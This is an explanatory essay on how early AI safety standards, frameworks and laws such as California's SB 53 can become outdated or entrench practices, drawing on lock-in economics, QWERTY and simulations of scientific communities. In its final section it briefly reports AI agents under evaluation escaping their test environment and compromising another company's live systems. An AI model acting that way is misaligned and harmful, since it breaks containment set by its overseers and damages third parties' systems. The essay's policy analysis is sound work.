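# Best-practice lock-in: how early AI safety standards can become outdated or entrench the status quo

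## What standards and best practices are, and what lock-in means

AI developers, industry groups, standards bodies and governments are agreeing on how to test advanced AI systems and make them safe, while the methods are still changing. Best-practice lock-in is the risk that these agreements stay in place after the knowledge behind them is outdated, so that developers keep using poor methods or never try better ones. The concern applies mostly to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI that is among the most capable at a given time.

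Agreements of this kind are becoming more common. In July 2026 a network of public AI institutes, with members including Kenya and the European Union, completed its first guidance on how to evaluate AI systems, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Two months later OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the self-regulator of US brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

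### Standards, best practices and consensus

A standard is a published document that states requirements or methods for common and repeated use. Standards bodies use a narrower definition. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, count a document as a standard only if its makers reached consensus and a recognised body approved it (*ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies*, 2019).

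In standards-setting, consensus means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantive issues from any important group of stakeholders, after a process that has tried to take every party's view into account. It "need not imply unanimity", so someone has to judge when opposition no longer counts as sustained. According to ISO's *Consumers and Standards*, the chair of the technical committee generally makes that judgment at the international level, in consultation with the committee's secretary and the project leader.

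Consensus shows outsiders that the important parties have stopped objecting, which is weak evidence that the method works. ISO/IEC do advise that standards rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". That is reasonable advice for a ladder standard but hard to follow in AI testing, where few results are consolidated. In a note that bears directly on lock-in, they also explain that calling a standard "current" means nobody has withdrawn or replaced it, and does not indicate whether it is valid.

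A best practice is a method that practitioners in a field currently regard as the best available, whether or not anyone has tested it against alternatives. It needs no formal approval, and people in AI tend to apply the label early. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of large AI developers, describes the measurement of AI safety as "still relatively immature" in a document titled *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) give advice on documents in which developers describe how their models should behave, and note that little independent guidance on writing them exists. The words "early" and "emerging" are accurate, but people who cite these documents can easily drop them.

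Lock-in means that a practice stays in use because switching would take a lot of money or effort, or because nobody is looking for a better one. A test that developers keep because it does best in regular comparisons with alternatives is not locked in, however long they have used it. The difficulty of switching is easier to observe than inattention, because people complain about the difficulty but don't record the methods they never tried.

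### Safety frameworks, if-then commitments and compute thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. The first appeared in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as in helping someone build a biological weapon, at which the developer thinks a model would pose a severe risk.

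Thresholds allow developers to make if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability. OpenAI, for example, promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 would have. These commitments depend on the test used to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. If the test is weak, a developer can keep its promise without ever applying the safeguards.

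A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a model falls under a rule. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer can estimate computation before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. But computation is only a proxy for danger, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* relays the worry that some companies will avoid the rule by staying just below the threshold.

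### How a practice hardens

A practice usually begins as one developer's method. The company can change it alone, though going back takes some staff time and means new results can't be compared with old ones. Companies do revise their practices. METR listed Anthropic's framework at version 2.2 in December 2025, and the reference list of *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) gives July 2026 as the effective date of version 3.4. SB 53 has since made changes slightly harder by requiring a large developer to comply with its own framework and to publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days.

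Other companies then copy the practice. Nobody decides that this should happen, although governments can encourage it. Before the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, British officials urged developers to publish their safety policies, partly so that practices would spread, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that developers could improve substantially by adopting their peers' leading practices, but cautions that a practice that works at one company may not work at another and that some of the methods needed to analyse risk may not exist yet. The last caution matters most for lock-in, because companies can copy only what somebody already does. Once most of them run the same test, a company that drops it has to explain why, even if its replacement is better.

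At the next stage, an industry consortium writes the shared practice down. Its member companies decide what the guidance says under their own rules, and they can revise it as soon as they agree. The Frontier Model Forum calls its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* "a snapshot of current practices". Such guidance becomes harder to reverse as other people build on it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would operate without government oversight and could launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would also accredit auditors, according to Li Jia's article on the plan for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Auditors who have trained and qualified in one method have a reason to want to keep it.

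Some public bodies are already looking ahead to formal standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK institute, AISI, says it wants to help establish best practice "that could later inform formal technical standards", though it says it does not want to impose requirements. Committees of national delegations, rather than companies, decide what goes into a formal standard. They take about three years on average to write an international standard and must review it at least every five years, so revising one means reassembling a large group and waiting for it to decide. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes company frameworks as agile but often leaving basic matters implicit, such as what counts as a risk, while formal risk management standards are mature and thorough but do not keep pace with AI. Formal standardisation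 of frontier AI has barely begun. Carmakers can base a safety argument on ISO 26262, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds no equivalent for frontier developers.

Standards remain voluntary until legislation or a contract cites them, and the manner of citation largely determines how hard it is to go back. ISO distinguishes several forms:

| How the law refers to the standard | Who can change what the law demands |
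|---|---|
| A named edition ("dated" reference) | The lawmaker or regulator only; a new edition has no legal effect until they act |
| The latest edition ("undated" reference) | The standards body, each time it revises the text |
| An official list, with a presumption that whoever follows a listed standard complies | The authority that keeps the list |

Europe's harmonised standards belong in the last row. Standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law it supports. The company may choose another method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough.

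The stages need not come in order. California's legislature went from company practice to statute without waiting for a formal standard. It found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", and two years after the first framework appeared, it required large developers to write and publish one. The companies still choose their own tests, but each framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so the law can already take in whatever a consortium agrees on next year.

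Undoing any of this takes another act of the legislature. From January 2027, a state department will recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but it can't change them itself. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to this arrangement in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). A law is also harder to retract once other states have copied it. Scott Singer and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

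Private parties can also make a practice harder to change. A customer can write a test into a purchase contract, and an insurer can make it a condition of cover. The developer then has to renegotiate with each of them before changing the test. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) counts government procurement and market pressure among the forces that spread nominally voluntary standards.

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and common practice in the trade is an obvious benchmark. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer's failure to red-team its model, meaning to attack it in search of weaknesses, would be strong evidence of a breach. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that following an accepted industry standard could help rebut a charge of recklessness, so long as the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. These are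 scholars' arguments about how courts would reason, not rulings. If they are right, judges would decide case by case, after the harm, and developers would have no committee to petition for a revision. The benchmark can still change, because the law's view of competent professional conduct shifts as a profession adopts a new tool, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out. But some developer has to go first, and one that replaces the accepted test with a better but unfamiliar one gives up part of its defence until the rest of the profession catches up.

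### Obsolescence and entrenchment

Lock-in can do two kinds of harm, which people who warn about it do not always separate. The first is obsolescence, when a standard no longer serves its purpose because technology or knowledge has advanced. The second is entrenchment, when a standard protects existing companies or methods, whether or not it is out of date.

A standard can become obsolete without entrenching any company. For example, a regulator might require every developer to give new models a written exam of 300 virology questions, and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60 percent. When the rule is written, the score is a good measure of the danger. Three years later, models work with search tools and laboratory software. A model that scores 50 percent from memory can be sold without the added safeguards, even though it can look up everything it got wrong. The exam costs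 almost nothing, so small developers can meet the requirement as easily as large ones, and no company gains an advantage. But the public is less protected, because the exam no longer detects the danger it was meant to measure.

Suppose instead that a rule requires each developer to recruit 200 novices, give half of them access to the model, and watch both groups attempt laboratory tasks for eight weeks in a secure facility. This is the best test anyone knows, and it stays the best. It costs $5 million per model, and the three largest developers have bought every place at the only two suitable facilities for the next two years. A newcomer with a safe model cannot get it to market. A technical review would still confirm the test every time, because it is sound as a measurement.

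These problems need different remedies. Revision fixes the outdated virology exam, but it doesn't help the newcomer, and frequent revision could make entry harder if every new edition requires new equipment and staff. Measures against entrenchment can also become outdated. California's SB 53 has computation and revenue thresholds partly because legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In the same findings, they acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

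### Why safety standards differ from plug shapes

Most everyday intuitions about lock-in come from compatibility standards, such as the shape of a plug. A plug is useful because it matches the sockets. The first household to adopt a better design would have no sockets to fit it, so everyone waits for others to switch and the inferior design survives. Bank cards and video formats work the same way.

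Safety standards mostly lack this property. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) classifies standards by purpose, separating those for interfaces and networks from those for processes, measurement and product testing, which cover most AI safety practices. Users of an AI model gain almost nothing when a competitor's model undergoes the same test. If a developer adopted a better test alone, its own users would be safer immediately. On this reasoning alone, safety practices should lock in less than plugs do.

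The people who check on developers have different needs. A regulator who wants to know which of two models is more dangerous needs results from the same test. Auditors need a fixed procedure to audit against, and a court needs some idea of what a careful developer normally does. Developers' current frameworks are difficult to compare. METR observes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most other developers, and Ziosi and colleagues ask for thresholds that outsiders can compare and interpret as levels of risk. California's legislators also found that developers' reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public, and called for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective".

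So in AI safety the benefits of a shared standard go largely to overseers, whereas with plugs they go to users. This makes change easier in one way, because a few dozen institutions have to agree to it rather than millions of households. It makes change harder in another, because an overseer who switches tests can no longer compare results with those from earlier years and earlier models. That loss is immediate and certain, while the benefit of a better test is uncertain and goes mostly to other people. Some safety standards do work like plugs. A common format for incident reports is useful mainly because everyone uses it, and a developer that adopts a better format on its own produces reports that nobody can pool with the rest.

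## Why some argue for waiting before agreeing on safety practices

People who want to wait oppose a committee or legislature mandating tests and safeguards before anybody knows which ones work. Few of them think that AI developers should neglect safety in the meantime, but they argue that the science is too young to choose mandatory practices and that a bad choice would be hard to undo. Anyone can assess the first claim by examining the current state of AI testing, but the second rests mostly on economic models, a long dispute about keyboards, and simulations of how groups learn.

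### The complaint that the science is too young

The argument became prominent in 2024 because of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety and security protocols. The state could have sued a developer over an inadequate protocol before any harm occurred. Developers would also have had to consider outside guidance. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis written for legislators, the bill defined this guidance to include the testing procedures of developers with comparable models, practices that academic or nonprofit experts generally recognised, and the output of standards-setting organisations. A test could therefore have gained legal weight simply because other companies were running it.

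Anthropic (2024) set out its objections in a July letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. The company agreed that AI models would probably be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent it. But it thought that enforcement before any harm made sense only in a mature industry, and AI safety was a field "where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months drafting the industry's first safety framework and still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch. The company called such policies "wet clay" and said that prescribing too much too soon risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices for the long term.

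Anthropic proposed that the state require companies to publish a protocol but let them decide what it contained. Officials could act against a company that failed to publish one or lied about following it. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the catastrophe. Legislators accepted some of these amendments and rejected others. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

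Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, also asked for delay in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" and that no standardised evaluations existed for judging whether a model could cause a critical harm. She read the bill as requiring firms to adhere to guidance that did not exist yet. Anthropic described the duty more mildly, as a requirement to consider the guidance. The difference may be small in practice, since a company that rejected official guidance would have to justify its decision if something went wrong. Both favoured waiting, but Lofgren doubted that there was much evidence for catastrophic risks, and Anthropic did not.

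In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic opposed rigid government standards because "evaluation methods become outdated within months". International standards usually take three years to write, so if Anthropic is right, developers would have moved on from today's best test long before a standard based on it was finished.

Anthropic did want one practice made compulsory. It proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their frameworks, partly so that they could not withdraw these disclosures later as models became more powerful. The law would leave the methods themselves open. Anthropic had an obvious interest in leaving the methods to companies like itself, which is a reason to check its reasoning carefully. But it also volunteered for liability after a catastrophe, which it would have been unlikely to do if it only wanted to escape regulation.

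Researchers outside the companies have reached a similar view. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews each stage of risk management and finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus. The 2023 ISO/IEC standards on AI risk and AI management were largely developed before frontier AI emerged, and they mostly address narrow, single-purpose systems. Some newer practices at AI companies also conflict with established risk management, so a standard that adopted either approach would take a side in a debate that experts have not resolved.

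The same review contains a reason not to wait on every practice. It separates problems that come from a lack of scientific consensus from failures to carry out what experts already agree on. Better science will not help a company that skips a step everybody recommends. Delaying agreement on all practices would give companies an excuse for these failures as well as time to settle the open questions, so a sensible case for waiting has to be made practice by practice.

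Dean Ball, a policy analyst and later the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has developed the argument furthest. In 2024 he compared AI models with car brakes. American rules specify how hard a driver should have to press the brake pedal in a test and how quickly the car must slow from 60 miles an hour. Rules this detailed help courts decide whether a manufacturer was at fault. Ball doubted that anyone knew enough to write comparable rules for an AI model. He wanted research to come first, then standards based on it, then laws that refer to the standards.

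By September 2025, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Ball was making the argument in terms of lock-in. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said, meaning that early rules restrict what people can do later. He worried that governments would help cause the bad future they were trying to prevent. Regulators might target rogue AI when the larger danger was the concentration of power in a few companies, or regulate models by training computation when it would be better to regulate the companies.

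Ball does not think there is plenty of time, and put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. He also changed his mind about legislation after new "reasoning models" impressed him, opposing SB 1047 in 2024 but supporting its successor, SB 53, in 2025. He told Wiblin that "you can do small things now," but not big, ambitious ones. Holden Karnofsky, who favours if-then commitments, has a related concern about commitments too rigid to correct.

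The Australian government has followed advice to wait. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes how Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, objected the next month. It argued that rules written in advance around typical uses would probably be either ineffective, because nobody yet knew the harms, or too restrictive. It later recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had checked existing law for gaps. By the end of 2025 the government had moved towards relying on existing law, and it now says it will not proceed with the guardrails at this time. The commission's advice had one advantage over most calls to wait for better science, because a review of existing law has an end, after which the government has to decide.

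Waiting is justified only if people learn something in the meantime and an early choice would be hard to reverse. Anthropic assumed the first condition when it predicted that best practices would emerge as companies experimented. Economists have a well-developed theory of choices that are hard to reverse.

### Switching costs

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how a market can settle on one of two technologies by accident and then be unable to leave it. The standard reference is his 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, users of two equally common types arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between option A and option B. Each option becomes more valuable as more people choose it.

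Suppose that the values are these:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10, plus 1 for each earlier user of A | 7, plus 1 for each earlier user of B |
| Type S | 7, plus 1 for each earlier user of A | 10, plus 1 for each earlier user of B |

At first, each user picks the option they naturally prefer, and the lead shifts back and forth depending on who arrives. If A gets ahead by nine users to five, the next S user would get 16 from A (7 plus 9) and 15 from B (10 plus 5), and so would choose A despite naturally preferring B. An R user would also choose A. Either way, A's lead grows to five, which gives the next user a stronger reason to choose A, and nobody chooses B again.

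A lead of three would have left the S user indifferent. According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a lead overrides a user's natural preference only if it exceeds that preference divided by the value of each extra user, here 3 divided by 1. If indifferent users toss a coin, the market locks in after twelve arrivals on average. A and B are equally likely to win, and even an observer who knew everyone's preferences could not predict which would.

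The example also shows why timing matters so much to people who worry about lock-in, since a small correction that would have worked early does nothing later. When A leads by four, a subsidy to B of slightly more than 1 would win back the next S user. After another hundred arrivals, A leads by 104 and the subsidy would have to exceed 101.

Neither option is better than the other in this version, so the lock-in does little harm. It can do harm when the options improve at different speeds. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) covers a simpler case in which all users are alike. Suppose A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each user, while B is worth 7 and gains 2. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and later users choose it for the same reason. After ten users, A is worth 20 to the next arrival, but B would have been worth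 27 if the same ten people had chosen it. The group ends up with the worse option even though each user chose sensibly given what the options were worth at the time.

How much of this applies to AI safety depends on why an option gains value with use. One reason is compatibility, which in safety testing matters mainly to regulators and auditors. Arthur's other reason, which doesn't depend on compatibility, is that people get better at a technique by using it, and designers build what they learn into the next version. A laboratory that has run the same biosecurity test on ten models knows which questions confuse the graders and which alarming scores meant little. A new test might be better in principle and still give less reliable results in its first year.

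That advantage may not last, however. Arthur noted that the market can keep both techniques if they reach a level where more use no longer improves them. Much of what a laboratory learns about a test concerns particular models, and loses value when those models are replaced. Laboratories can also choose again with every new model, whereas Arthur's users choose only once. Both facts make the permanent lock-in he described less likely for safety tests than for railway gauges. But institutions that depend on a test, such as accredited auditors and contracts, are probably harder to switch to a new one than the laboratory's own staff.

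Arthur's work is awkward support for waiting, because the market he describes locks in without a standards body or regulator. If legislators hold back for three years while four laboratories copy the first one's test, that test can still gain the lead of four that locks it in. Arthur suggested that a government could pay people to explore promising but unpopular options. The economic historian Paul David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, likewise thought that public policy should try to keep options open for longer than impatient companies would. For AI safety, that would mean funding rival tests rather than leaving the choice to whichever company publishes first.

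Firms can also keep using an old standard when all of them would prefer a new one. Suppose that two laboratories would each gain 3 if both adopted a new test, but one that switched alone would lose 4, because nobody could compare its results with earlier ones. A laboratory should switch only if it thinks the other is more than 57 percent likely to do the same. If both put the chance at 50 percent, both keep the old test and miss the gain of 3.

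In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed how firms can get stuck on an old standard when a better one is available. They found that this doesn't happen if firms know each other's preferences and would all gain from switching together. The last firm will switch once the others have, the firm before it can predict this and will switch too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm. When firms are uncertain about each other's preferences, several may be willing to join a switch but not to start one. Talking to each other solves the problem when they all want the change, but it can make inertia worse when their preferences differ.

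A later article, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986), showed that when a change has to be gradual, early movers bear a disproportionate share of the burden of incompatibility. It also described the opposite failure to lock-in, in which users rush to a new standard and strand everyone who invested in the old one.

These findings depend on compatibility, so they apply to AI safety where overseers need comparable test results. They also imply that industry groups can help their members switch standards, which critics of early agreement tend to overlook. Consortium members meet regularly and can find out whether the others would switch too. If six laboratories agree on a replacement date, none has to go first. This works best when they all prefer the replacement, and less well if one sells the old test or scores unusually well on it.

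### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. In 1873, Christopher Sholes found that an alphabetical layout made his machine jam, so he rearranged the keys to keep the typing bars apart. Remington produced about a thousand of these machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives three causes for the layout's survival: typists' skills had to match the machines, a more common layout was cheaper to train for, and people who had learned one keyboard could not easily switch to another. August Dvorak's 1932 layout never displaced it, although supporters reported that his was much faster.

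In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accepted that QWERTY was everywhere but questioned the evidence that it was worse than the Dvorak layout. The best-known evidence was a 1944 US Navy study, which they found poorly controlled and possibly influenced by the layout's inventor, August Dvorak. A 1956 government study by Earle Strong provided evidence against switching. Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak, and they needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further training, they improved less than a comparison group that stayed with QWERTY. If Strong was right, an office that refused to switch was making a reasonable decision.

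Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, gave the critics some support by finding that each of the related layouts used in different countries was a highly efficient adaptation to its users' needs and technical problems. Liebowitz and Margolis also proposed a stricter classification, in which an old choice that turns out badly is a market failure only if people could have recognised and reached the better outcome at the time. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, wrote that this classification was of limited use at best for studying history, and misleading about policy.

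The critics have the stronger case on typing speed, because nobody has produced good evidence of a large loss. That doesn't refute Arthur's model, which shows that markets can settle on an inferior option but not how often they do. But it should make people careful about calling an AI safety practice locked in before they have run a rival test on the same models and shown that it finds more problems. The keyboard dispute lasted decades largely because so few people had properly compared the keyboards.

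### Narrowed search

A shared practice can also do harm by stopping people from comparing alternatives. James March described the general problem in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He distinguished exploitation, getting better at what an organisation already does, from exploration, trying things that may not work. Exploitation brings results sooner and more reliably, so organisations tend to drift towards it.

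March built a simulation in which members of an organisation gradually adopt its official beliefs, while the organisation revises those beliefs by learning from members whose own are more accurate. When members adopted the official beliefs quickly, everyone agreed sooner, but on beliefs that were less accurate on average. The organisation had too little time to learn from dissenters before they conformed.

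In another version of March's model, the world kept changing. Once an organisation's members all held the same beliefs, they had nobody left to learn from, so the organisation could no longer adapt and its knowledge became outdated. A moderate flow of newcomers who had not yet absorbed the official view prevented this. AI evaluation resembles this version more closely, because new AI models keep changing what a good test has to detect. March's mechanism does not depend on compatibility, so it would operate even among laboratories that never compared scores, provided they all took their methods from the same document.

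A laboratory can reject a better test by chance. Suppose an established test catches 50 percent of the faults in a model and a new one would catch 60 percent, although nobody knows this yet. If a laboratory tries the new test on ten known faults and drops it if it finds four or fewer, it will drop the better test about 17 percent of the time.

Now suppose six laboratories are interested. If one runs the pilot and the other five follow its result, there is a 17 percent chance that all six abandon the better test. If each runs its own pilot and decides alone, that chance is about 2 in 100,000.

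Each laboratory has a 17 percent chance of error in either arrangement, so on average about one in six drops the better test. With separate pilots, however, the mistakes no longer coincide. At least one laboratory almost certainly keeps using the new test, and its later results can correct the others. When all six drop the test together, no further results arrive and the error becomes permanent.

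Sharing results is useful if every laboratory finishes its pilot first, because the harm comes from stopping early. If all six complete their pilots and pool the results, they have 60 trials, and the chance that the new, better test scores below half is only about 4.5 percent. Each laboratory is then less likely to make a mistake than it would be alone. If the laboratories instead take turns and quit as soon as the running total falls below half, the chance of abandoning the better test is 17 percent after the first laboratory and about 22 percent after the second, and it can only rise from there.

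Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, studied the same problem in networks of researchers. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), each simulated scientist chooses between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better. After each round of trials, the scientists compare their own results with those of the colleagues they are connected to, then use whichever method seems better. Only trials of the new method produce more evidence about it.

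Zollman compared networks in which every scientist saw everyone's results with networks in which each scientist saw only a few neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed faster but settled on the worse method more often, because one unlucky run of results could discourage the whole group at once. In a sparse network, poor results spread slowly, so some scientists were still testing the new method when better results came in.

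In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman applied the idea to stomach ulcers. Some early researchers had suspected that bacteria caused them. In 1954, E. D. Palmer examined samples from more than a thousand patients, found no bacteria, and persuaded most of the field to abandon the hypothesis. Palmer had not used a stain that would have shown the bacteria. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the hypothesis in the 1980s and turned out to be right. Zollman also found that stubborn scientists could protect a group from abandoning a correct hypothesis too early, even in a well-connected network. But if the scientists were stubborn and also communicated poorly, the group might not agree for a very long time.

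Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested this result by rerunning the model with a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Sparse communication helped only in a small part of that range, where the problem was hard to learn about because the community was small, each scientist ran few trials, and the new method was only slightly better. Outside those conditions, fully connected groups were about as reliable and faster. They also questioned whether such models could guide real scientific communities.

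AI safety testing falls on both sides of this boundary. An automated test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests can be run thousands of times. With 100 trials in the earlier example, the chance that the better test scores below half is under 2 percent, and with 1,000 it is less than one in a billion. Laboratories therefore lose little by sharing everything and agreeing quickly on tests like these. By contrast, a study that recruits volunteers to attempt laboratory work with a model's help may produce only a few dozen results in a year, and only a handful of organisations can run one. The conditions of Zollman's model hold much better for such studies, and an early standard could lead laboratories to abandon a good method after one disappointing trial.

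The large samples are also somewhat suspect. A thousand prompts written by one team for one model may all miss the same problems, so they are not a thousand independent trials. Repeating them gives a precise measurement of something that may be irrelevant.

Some supporters of closer collaboration between laboratories share a version of this worry, which they call groupthink. Laboratories that work closely together on safety may develop fewer approaches, become complacent about the same risks, and overlook others. A company might also cut its own safety research because it can use a rival's. Many safety researchers at different companies already know one another, and most of the companies are near San Francisco, so they were never fully independent. The supporters recommend encouraging dissent and still think that collaboration does more good than harm. March and Zollman suggest a more specific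 measure, letting some laboratories keep running an unfashionable test until it has had a fair trial.

A standard does not have to stop a laboratory from trying other tests after it runs the required one. But laboratories may try fewer alternatives if the required test uses up the testing budget, or if managers take the existence of a standard as proof that the question is settled. Both are likely at a company racing to release a model, but these are claims about how managers behave, which no simulation can establish.

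### How a minimum becomes a maximum

The law can give managers a reason to do no more than a safety standard requires. Legislators usually intend a standard to be a minimum that good companies will exceed, but if following it also protects a company from lawsuits, the company may gain nothing by doing more.

Suppose a developer has run the test that a statute requires, and the model still has a 2 percent chance of causing $500 million of harm, an expected loss of $10 million. Another round of testing would cost $1 million and reduce the chance to 1.4 percent, which lowers the expected loss to $7 million. A developer that has to pay for the harm will buy the extra testing, because it spends $1 million to save $3 million. But if the statute shields any company that ran the required test from liability, the victims bear the loss and the extra round saves the developer nothing, so a company that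 cares only about its costs will skip it.

Worse, the shield penalizes a developer for replacing the required test with a better one. If a different test cost the same and reduced the chance of harm to 1 percent, society would gain $5 million from the switch. But a developer that switched would lose the shield, and its expected liability would rise from zero to $5 million. Running both tests would keep the shield but double the cost of testing, with no saving in liability. Developers therefore gain nothing by doing more than the standard requires, and the penalty for replacing the required test locks it in.

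Legal protection for developers who follow accepted safety practices can entrench those practices even when compatibility doesn't matter, and even for a single developer with no competitors. But the protection has to be strong, and courts often refuse to grant it. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tug owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug operators did not supply radios at the time, but the court held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a new device. Under that rule, a developer still has some reason to improve on common practice.

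Legislators and higher courts can make the shield much stronger. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. Ball has proposed a strong shield for AI too. Private bodies would set technical standards and certify developers who meet them, and certification would protect those developers from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models.

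This seems to conflict with his warnings about path dependency, although the plan has safeguards. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. The certifying bodies would audit developers every year, and a government body would audit and relicense the certifiers. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the certifiers update their standards, because an audit against an outdated test would show only that the developer had run that test.

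Anthropic's 2024 proposal did not include the legal shield. This preserves the incentive to keep improving, at least up to the level of the best-regarded companies. It also brings back the problem the letter was meant to avoid, because after a disaster a court would have to decide what best practice had been in a field where, by Anthropic's own account, nobody knew. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to do what the other laboratories were doing. Jonas Schuett and colleagues would have the rule state a safety goal and leave the method open, but a court judging whether a method was good enough would still be tempted to compare it with what everyone else had used.

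## Why others argue for agreeing on standards early

Most people who want early standards accept that the science of AI safety is immature. But they argue that companies have to test their models somehow in the meantime, and without a standard will follow whatever habits they develop, which nobody may ever have examined.

Some supporters of early agreement also worry about lock-in. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues warned that premature government action "could risk ossification". They concluded that governments should invest in standards and testing methods straight away and update the requirements regularly. They would reserve licensing, one of the toughest measures, for activities where evidence suggests a risk of large-scale harm. Experts would start drafting standards early, but governments wouldn't immediately compel anyone to follow them.

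### Habits that nobody chose

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had documented erosion in the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights, but the shuttle kept returning safely, and each return made the next launch easier to approve. Managers had once needed proof that a launch was safe, but by the night before the disaster, engineers who wanted to postpone had to prove that it was unsafe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process, in which departures from a safety norm become normal because nothing bad happens.

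*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the same process. They lack mature procedures like the ones NASA departed from, so whatever they already do becomes the baseline. If a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm after release, people take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and compromised another company's live systems. Even if a test environment has contained ten models, that is poor evidence that it will contain a more capable one.

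The historical cases can't show how common such drift is, because Barkett and colleagues chose three famous failures (the others are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes). They acknowledge this, and also that the signs they see in AI companies, such as departing safety researchers and repeatedly revised safety policies, could come from organisations that are learning. They suggest checking whether the policy revisions follow new safety findings, which would probably indicate learning, or competitive events, which would probably indicate drift. The question can't be settled until someone has made that comparison.

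NASA drifted despite its mature procedures, and Boeing despite five decades of experience with the 737, which is a more awkward problem for supporters of early standards. Barkett and colleagues themselves doubt that adding rules would be enough, because people can drift while following every rule. They would let safety staff stop a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, and would require positive evidence of safety before each stage of deployment. A standard could require both, and rules about who decides and who has to prove what probably go out of date more slowly than a particular test.

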